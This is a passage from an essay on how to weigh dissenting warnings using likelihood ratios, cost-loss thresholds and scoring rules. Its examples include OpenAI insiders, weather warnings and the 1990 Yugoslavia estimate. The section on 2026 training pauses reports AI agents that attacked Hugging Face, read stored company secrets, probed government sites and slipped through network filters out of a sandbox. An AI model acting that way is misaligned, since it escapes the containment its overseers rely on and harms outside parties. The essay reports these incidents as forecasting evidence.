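Contracts also distort what colleagues do say. A non-disparagement agreement stops people from criticising the company but not from praising it, so reassurance from someone who has signed one is weak evidence. Published research can be one-sided for a similar reason. Fortune (2024) reported that Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish work on the risks of advanced AI. Windows Central, citing *WIRED*, reports that at least two researchers left OpenAI because it had become so guarded about its research. The analyst should therefore not read much into a lack of alarming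 papers from a laboratory.

### What insiders have predicted

Most public warnings from insiders have named no event that anyone could score.

| Date | Who warned | What they warned of | Can anyone score it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, in a private memo | Dishonesty by Sam Altman, the chief executive | No, it was a complaint and not a forecast |
| 2023–24 | Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI safety researcher | Security too weak to protect the company's secrets | Partly, but it had no deadline |
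| June 2024 | 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in the "Right to Warn" letter | Serious risks that confidentiality agreements stopped them from discussing | No, it named no event or date |
| February 2026 | An OpenAI researcher who resigned | Manipulation of users through advertising in ChatGPT | Not without a definition and a date |
| October 2026 | Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired | A culture in which staff no longer speak freely about safety | Perhaps, with anonymous surveys |

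Sutskever's memo shows how little the public can learn before a governance crisis. He later testified that he had sent OpenAI's independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Kokotajlo has said that his concerns about the company's culture began before then, but such concerns are not a forecast of a dismissal. Only the few people planning the dismissal could have justified giving it a high probability, and they kept the plan secret. Ordinary employees are therefore likely to have a lower hit rate for boardroom crises than for accidents in systems they work on.

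Aschenbrenner gave a more specific warning, telling the board that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. The company fired him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. DailyAI's *OpenAI data breach* quotes a spokeswoman who denied that his concerns led to his departure and disputed many of his later claims. Two events in 2026 support his warning only if it is read loosely, because neither is a proven theft by a foreign government. In July OpenAI's own agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) mentions the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room.

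Several departures at once amount to several warnings only if the people leaving give their own reasons. In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's work on controlling very advanced AI, announced almost together that they were leaving, soon after Kokotajlo and another safety researcher, William Saunders, had left. Leike at first posted only "I resigned" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Kokotajlo suspected that the others shared his view that OpenAI was "fairly close" to artificial general intelligence and unready for it, but he couldn't speak for all of them, so unless they gave their own reasons, an analyst had only his warning and a guess about their views.

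The alarms may also be about different things. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* covers the resignation over advertising and two other cases. OpenAI had fired a safety executive after she opposed the release of AI erotica, though the company gave a different reason, which she denied. An engineer had written a post about the threat AI posed, alluding to job losses. None of the three predicted that a model would escape from a test, so together they provide almost no evidence about whether one would.

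OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers in October 2026 is hard to judge from outside. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni wrote in an open letter that the way OpenAI had talked about their dismissals may have discouraged others from raising concerns. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company replied that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak wrote that OpenAI had fired him over how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, which he considered part of his job. Whichever account is right, other employees may now be warier of talking to outside evaluators, so their silence is weaker evidence that they have no concerns than it was in September.

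### The training pauses of 2026

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced the company's first pause on 18 August. For two weeks, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The main reasons it gave were the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might cross the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

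The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that an agent in a training run, which was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, and adopted offline training environments, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes the company's safeguards, which include containing models in closed environments during research and monitoring them closely once staff begin to use them.

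Even these well-documented events could cause trouble for a forecaster. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the first halt to July, but OpenAI announced its two-week pause in August. People could therefore have disputed the answer to a question about whether OpenAI would "pause training in August".

People inside OpenAI had anticipated something like its models' attack on Hugging Face. In a *Financial Times* report quoted by OODA Loop, some insiders said OpenAI had received warnings that its training approach could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident". On 1 July, OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj told a conference that models might try to break through security "in an overzealous fashion" while trying to help, according to The Stack. The attack happened within about two weeks of his talk.

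Both warnings described the right kind of event, but neither came with a known probability or deadline. The *Financial Times* found its sources after the attack, when anyone who had warned of one had a reason to mention it. Bhardwaj was explaining how OpenAI isolates its agents, and security engineers describe possible attacks in any year. If staff voice such concerns before 90% of serious breaches and in 50% of quiet periods, the likelihood ratio is 1.8, and a warning raises a 2% forecast only to 3.5%.

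The agents' unauthorised internet access in May could be much stronger evidence, because it was a small version of the accident itself, but that depends on how often small escapes happen without a serious breach following. If they happen before 60% of serious breaches but in only 3% of quiet periods, the ratio is 20 and the forecast rises to 29%. If they happen in 30% of quiet periods, the ratio is only 2 and the forecast stays below 4%. An anonymous employee told *TIME*, in a remark also quoted by The Decoder, that "models have broken out of sandboxes before" (closed test environments) and that staff always try to patch the holes. Only OpenAI has the records needed to tell whether 3% or 30% is closer.

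By September the starting probability had also changed. The public knew that OpenAI's agents had escaped and that the company had paused work, so warning of another pause took much less inside knowledge. OpenAI itself predicted, when it announced the September pause, that it would have to "hit pause" again. It gave no deadline, so that forecast can never be proved wrong.

### What the law protects

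Whistleblower laws affect which warnings reach an analyst. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone at the company with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The act defines a catastrophe roughly as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The company can't use a contract to stop such a report, and large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The act doesn't protect an employee who goes to a journalist, and many accidents would be too small to count as catastrophes.

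The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects current and former workers who report to their company or to the authorities, and no contract can waive that protection. It also protects people who go public, but only in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public. The employee still has to point to a breach, which may be difficult when the company uses the dangerous model only internally, as was the case with the model most responsible for the Hugging Face attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover that model.

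Federal protection in the United States is thinner. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but in 2026 OpenAI was still asking Congress for mandatory national safety rules. AI workers have had to rely mainly on older laws, such as the rule that a company can't stop staff from reporting possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI has also backed California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. Auditors with enough access could check some of the facts that the analyst can't.

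These laws protect detailed reports to officials better than statements to the public, so the warnings an analyst reads may be vaguer than those a regulator receives. A colleague who has said nothing publicly may have filed a confidential report.

Protection also makes it less risky for employees to give warnings, which tends to raise both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Suppose a new law raises an employee's hit rate from 10% to 30% and the false-alarm rate from 0.5% to 3%. For the regulator who receives the reports, one warning now multiplies the odds of an accident by 10 instead of 20. But silence becomes more reassuring, because it multiplies the odds by 0.72 instead of 0.90.

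### Specific and general warnings

Suppose the question is whether a model will escape from a closed test at a particular laboratory and attack another company's systems within three months. The assumed base rate is 2%, which would be too low for OpenAI after the summer of 2026. Two employees warn of an attack. One says, "Agents in this test got on to the internet twice last month, and nobody has fixed the gap." The other says, "This company is reckless, and something terrible is going to happen."

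Suppose there are 20 attacks in a thousand periods, and that specific and general warnings each come before 40% of attacks. Suppose also that specific warnings come in 5% of quiet periods and general ones in 20%. General warnings are more common in quiet periods because a worried person can feel that a company is reckless at almost any time.

| Warning | Before an attack | In a quiet period | Likelihood ratio | Forecast |
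|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 8 | 49 | 8 | 14% |
| General | 8 | 196 | 2 | 4% |

Another advantage of a specific warning is that somebody may be able to check it. Suppose its facts are correct in 35 of the 40 percentage points of the hit rate, but in only 2 of the 5 points of the false-alarm rate. If a check confirms the facts, the ratio is 35 ÷ 2, or 17.5, and the forecast rises to 26%. If the check shows they are wrong, the ratio is 5 ÷ 3, and the forecast falls to 3.3%. After a general warning, the forecast would stay at 4% because there is nothing to check.

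The analyst can find out which kind of warning it is by asking the employee:

- What exactly do you expect to happen, and by when?
- What did you see yourself, on what date, and what did you hear from others?
- Which log, message or test result would confirm it, and who else has seen it?
- How often has the same thing happened before without an accident?
- What probability would you have given before you saw it?
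- Do the colleagues who know about it disagree with you, or are they unable to speak?
- What have you signed, and what do you gain or lose if people believe you?
- What would you expect to see next month if you were wrong?

The staff who noticed agents on the internet in May 2026 could have answered most of these questions. The signers of the 2024 letter could not have answered many in public, since their complaint was that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking. A vague statement can therefore conceal a specific warning. If an employee refuses to give details, the analyst should ask whether a regulator or outside evaluator has received them and found them convincing. Without such confirmation, the forecast should stay close to 4%.

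## Acting on a warning and revising it as time passes

An employer who receives a forecast of 4% still has to decide whether to do anything about it. Weather forecasters use the *cost-loss rule*, which is to take a precaution when

probability of the event > cost of the precaution ÷ loss it would prevent

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to Aesop's fable. If six villagers each give up an hour's work worth $10 to run to the hillside, responding to the boy costs $60. A wolf would kill about three sheep worth $200 each, a loss of $600, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Even if he judged every chance perfectly, up to 90% of his warnings could be false, but the villagers stopped listening after two or three false alarms.

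In the running case, suppose the employer is considering four precautions, each against a separate loss.

| Precaution | Cost | Loss it would prevent | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update the evacuation plan | $1,000 | $200,000 | 0.5% |
| Move records and equipment abroad | $10,000 | $500,000 | 2% |
| Send staff home | $100,000 | $1 million | 10% |
| Sell the warehouse at a discount | $600,000 | $1.5 million | 40% |

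At 1%, the only precaution worth taking is updating the evacuation plan. At 4%, the employer should also move the records. A rise from 1% to 4% changes the decision about any precaution that costs between 1% and 4% of the loss it would prevent. Even a rise from 1% to 30% doesn't change the decision about the warehouse. If that were the only decision, the employer could ignore the disagreement between the dissenter and the nine.

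The analyst shouldn't raise the forecast just because a coup would be terrible. A larger loss already lowers the threshold for acting, so raising the forecast as well would count the loss twice. Roulston and Smith point out that a forecaster who gives a plain yes-or-no warning is guessing at the readers' costs and their tolerance for false alarms. An embassy and a shipping company can both use a forecast of 4%, even if only one of them should act on it.

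The rule keeps average losses as low as possible, but an organisation that couldn't survive one huge loss may want to act sooner. In *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, Stephenson (2025) considers a hazard that strikes on one day in 30 and a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss. Average losses in this example are lowest when the forecasting system has a false-alarm rate of 8% and detects 48% of the events. Protection against a very bad month is best at a false-alarm rate of 23%, when the system detects 75% of them.

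*Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to past records from five volcanoes. At Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, the researchers estimate that acting on a computer model's alerts would have cut losses by about 90%, despite 40 false alarms. This estimate is based on one eruption, which they already knew about.

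Their results for Whakaari in New Zealand suggest that taking forecasts at face value can be a mistake. They assumed that a false alarm costs $0.5 million and a missed eruption costs $4 million on average, so acting is worthwhile when the chance of an eruption is above about 12.5%. But the best threshold for the model's output was about 0.89, so the output is probably far higher than the true chance of an eruption. An employer who compares an overconfident dissenter's 30% with the thresholds in the table would make a similar mistake.

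### Paying for an observation

Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that the dissenter's estimate of 30% is right and a 90% chance that the other nine's estimate of 1% is right. The forecast is then 3.9%, so the staff stay. If the employer learned for certain that the dissenter was right, it would spend $100,000 to avoid an expected loss of $300,000, a gain of $200,000. There is only a 10% chance of learning this, so finding out which estimate is right is worth at most $20,000 for this decision.

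Real observations are less conclusive. Suppose the dissenter's case depends on the presidential guard going unpaid, and a contact at a bank can find out whether the guard has been paid. The chance that the guard is unpaid is 80% if the dissenter's view is right and 10% if the nine are right. The forecast would rise to about 15% if the guard is unpaid, which is enough to send the staff home, and fall to 1.7% if it has been paid. The check is worth about $7,900, far more than a phone call costs. For the warehouse, the check is worth nothing, because neither answer would bring the forecast near 40%.

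McCone's request for reconnaissance flights over Cuba was valuable for the same reason. But an observation settles a dispute only if both sides accept the test beforehand. The dissenter and the nine should agree on who will check, by what date, and how late a guard's pay must be to count as unpaid. Both sides should also write down what they would forecast after each possible answer. Otherwise, either side can explain away an answer that counts against it.

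Writing these forecasts down can also reveal faulty reasoning. A person's present forecast must equal the average of their two possible new forecasts, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. A dissenter at 30% who would go to 45% if the guard is unpaid, but stay at 30% if it has been paid, is contradicting themselves. If nobody's forecast would change either way, the disagreement isn't about the guard's pay, and the analyst should look for another test.

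### How a warning ages

Suppose the dissenter gives a 30% chance of a coup within six months, with the same risk each month. The chance of no coup in six months is then 70%, and the chance of no coup in the first three is √0.70, or about 84%. If three months pass without a coup, the dissenter's own forecast for the remaining three should be about 16%.

The quiet months are also weak evidence against the dissenter. Suppose the analyst first considered the dissenter's forecast of 30% and a rival forecast of 1% equally likely to be right. The chance of three quiet months was 84% if the dissenter was right and 99.5% if the rival was. The probability that the dissenter is right therefore falls only from 50% to 46%.

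| Quiet months so far | Dissenter's forecast for the time left | Chance the dissenter's view is right | Analyst's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 50% | 15.5% |
| 3 | 16% | 46% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 6% | 43% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 0% | 41% | 0% |

The analyst's forecast halves after three months without a coup, mainly because half the time has passed. An employer who sent staff home at 15.5% could bring them back then, because the forecast is below the 10% threshold, without deciding that the dissenter was wrong. After six months without a coup, the analyst's trust in the dissenter has fallen only from 50% to 41%, because a correct 30% forecast is followed by no coup seven times in ten. If the dissenter had said 90%, the same six months would have cut that trust to 9%.

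Risk often isn't the same every month. If the dissenter expects trouble only after an election in the fifth month, three quiet months are almost no evidence against the warning, and the dissenter's forecast should still be 30%. If the danger was a protest planned for the first week, most of the 30% should disappear once that week passes quietly. The analyst should therefore ask about timing as soon as the dissenter gives the warning, because a dissenter who supplies it later can choose dates that fit the quiet months.

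A dissenter who says "30% in the next six months" in January and repeats it in July is making a new forecast, not contradicting the first, which has expired. If they renew the warning every six months for three years and nothing happens, trust in them falls from 50% to 11%.

This test doesn't work on an undated warning. "A coup is coming" could still be true after any number of quiet months, so its author never has to lower the forecast or admit a false alarm. The analyst can ask the dissenter for the chance of a coup within three months, one year and five years. If the dissenter won't answer, the analyst should write down an expiry date and stop counting the warning after that date unless new evidence has arrived.

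### The Yugoslavia estimate

In October 1990 the American intelligence agencies forecast that Yugoslavia would "cease to function as a federal state within one year" and probably dissolve within two. Slovenia and Croatia declared independence in June 1991, and war followed. The forecast had no apparent effect on policy, according to *Unheeded Warning of War* (Treverton and Miles, 2015), a study for the CIA based partly on interviews with former officials.

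The forecast predicted major violence in Kosovo, which didn't break out then, and underestimated how fast Yugoslavia would descend into civil war. The first draft had concluded that the country would "muddle through". Marten van Heuven, the intelligence officer in charge, visited Belgrade during the drafting, came back convinced that Yugoslavia was heading for a violent breakup, and assigned a new drafter. All the agencies approved the final version without a dissenting note.

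Some policymakers didn't believe the warning. The State Department's European bureau had long accepted the American embassy's view that Yugoslavia would survive and become a democracy. The ambassador recalled that European governments had responded "with a yawn" when Washington warned them earlier that year. Van Heuven thought people who had worked on Yugoslavia for years found it especially hard to accept that the country might break up.

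Others believed the forecast but did nothing. They were preparing for war with Iraq and trying to cope with the decline of the Soviet Union. James Dobbins, then a senior State Department official, said a crisis a year away looked like a problem to "deal with later". David Gompert, on the White House staff, said the estimate confirmed what he already knew but offered no course of action whose consequences "would not be horrible". Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, didn't think the region important enough to justify military intervention.

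The cost-loss rule explains why a better forecast wouldn't have led this second group to act. If no available action would prevent any of the loss, acting isn't justified even at a probability of 100%. The officials who doubted the forecast needed better evidence, but this group already believed it and needed an option worth its cost.

Treverton and Miles recommend that warnings include opportunities to act. Van Heuven objected that recommending policy was not the purpose of the 1990 estimate on Yugoslavia, and that adding options would probably have lost it the agencies' unanimous support. Analysts can avoid much of this difficulty by agreeing on the forecast first and then attaching a separate list of precautions, each with its threshold. Such a list might not have helped in 1990, when senior officials wanted to leave Yugoslavia to the Europeans. The officials' memories are also an uncertain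 guide to what they believed at the time, since by late 1991 anyone could say they had learned nothing new from the estimate.

### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

If people ignore warnings after a few false alarms, acting on a 4% forecast today could make it harder to get anyone to act next year. Most of the evidence on this comes from weather warnings. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, so researchers can compare places with more and fewer false alarms.

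*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false. Expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher when that share was one standard deviation higher. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015), drawing on interviews conducted soon after warnings, found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action, but they didn't think they had more false alarms than other people did. Nearly two-thirds of all respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale.

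Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed over 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found no link between a county's actual share of false alarms and protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

Research on floods in Japan is just as divided. Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima (2025), in *Does the Performance of a Flood Early Warning System Affect Casualties*, studied 127 municipalities hit by the 2018 floods and found more deaths and injuries where false alarms were more common. But they had false-alarm figures only for whole prefectures, so they were comparing just four values, and any other difference between the prefectures could have produced the result. Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, found that among 997 residents of Kyushu,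 those who perceived more false alarms were less likely to evacuate. The effect was weaker among those who felt pleased or relieved when a flood didn't come. Matsuda, Kotani and Onishi (2025), in *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions*, found no significant effect of perceived false alarms among 419 residents of Chiba.

These studies suggest that false alarms may reduce response to later warnings, but they don't suggest that a few of them eliminate it. None of the studies tested officials or managers reading forecasts from someone they know. Such readers have good reason to listen less to someone who gives many false alarms, provided they don't count every quiet period after a 30% forecast as a false alarm.

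One response is to warn only when the probability is well above the cost-loss threshold. In Roulston and Smith's model, this can more than halve costs when confident forecasts are common and people are only mildly intolerant of false alarms. It cuts costs by less than 5% when confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, as may be true of coups. Stating the probability in the warning looks more promising. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports research by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn in which people were more likely to trust and follow weather warnings that included a probability.

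### Keeping records and rewarding dissent

The analyst should record the likelihood ratio and the reasons for it before the outcome is known. An entry might read: "3 March. Started at 1%. Hit rate about 50%, false-alarm rate about 10%, so ratio 5. Forecast 4.8% for a coup by 3 September. Moved records abroad; staff stayed." The analyst then can't claim after a coup to have taken the warning more seriously than the entry shows, and if no coup happens, anyone who calls the move a panic has to explain which number was wrong.

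With enough entries, the analyst can check the ratios. If they are accurate, roughly two events should follow forty forecasts of about 5%. The analyst should also score every forecast a dissenter makes, preferably with the logarithmic score.

Ordinary scoring gives people little reason to notice a danger early. Suppose a tournament averages each person's logarithmic score over the 365 days a question is open. If a coup happens, someone who moved from 1% to 30% gains 3.4 points for each day they spent at 30%, but moving one day sooner improves their average by less than 0.01. An employer who could use an extra day's warning may want to reward it far more than this scoring rule does.

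One objection to such rewards is that they encourage false alarms. Suppose an employer pays $10,000 to anyone who gave a coup at least a 30% chance before it happened, with no penalty for being wrong. A forecaster who privately thinks the chance is 1% in each of 100 countries could issue that warning for all of them and expect to earn $10,000 a year, while producing about 99 false alarms.

A better scheme rewards a forecaster for improving on the consensus and penalizes them for doing worse. On the logarithmic score, saying 30% when the consensus is 1% gains 3.4 points if there is a coup and loses 0.35 if there isn't. Someone who believes the chance is 1% would expect to lose 0.31 points by saying 30%, while someone who believes it is 30% would expect to gain 0.78. The employer can multiply the points on the most important questions, but must choose the multiplier before the outcome is known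 and apply it to both gains and losses.

Even then, an honest dissenter who forecasts 30% loses points seven times out of ten, so one bad year is no reason to dismiss them. Dissenters should also be scored against the consensus from the day before they spoke. If the benchmark moved with the group, a dissenter who persuaded the other nine would lose the reward and have a reason to keep the evidence secret.
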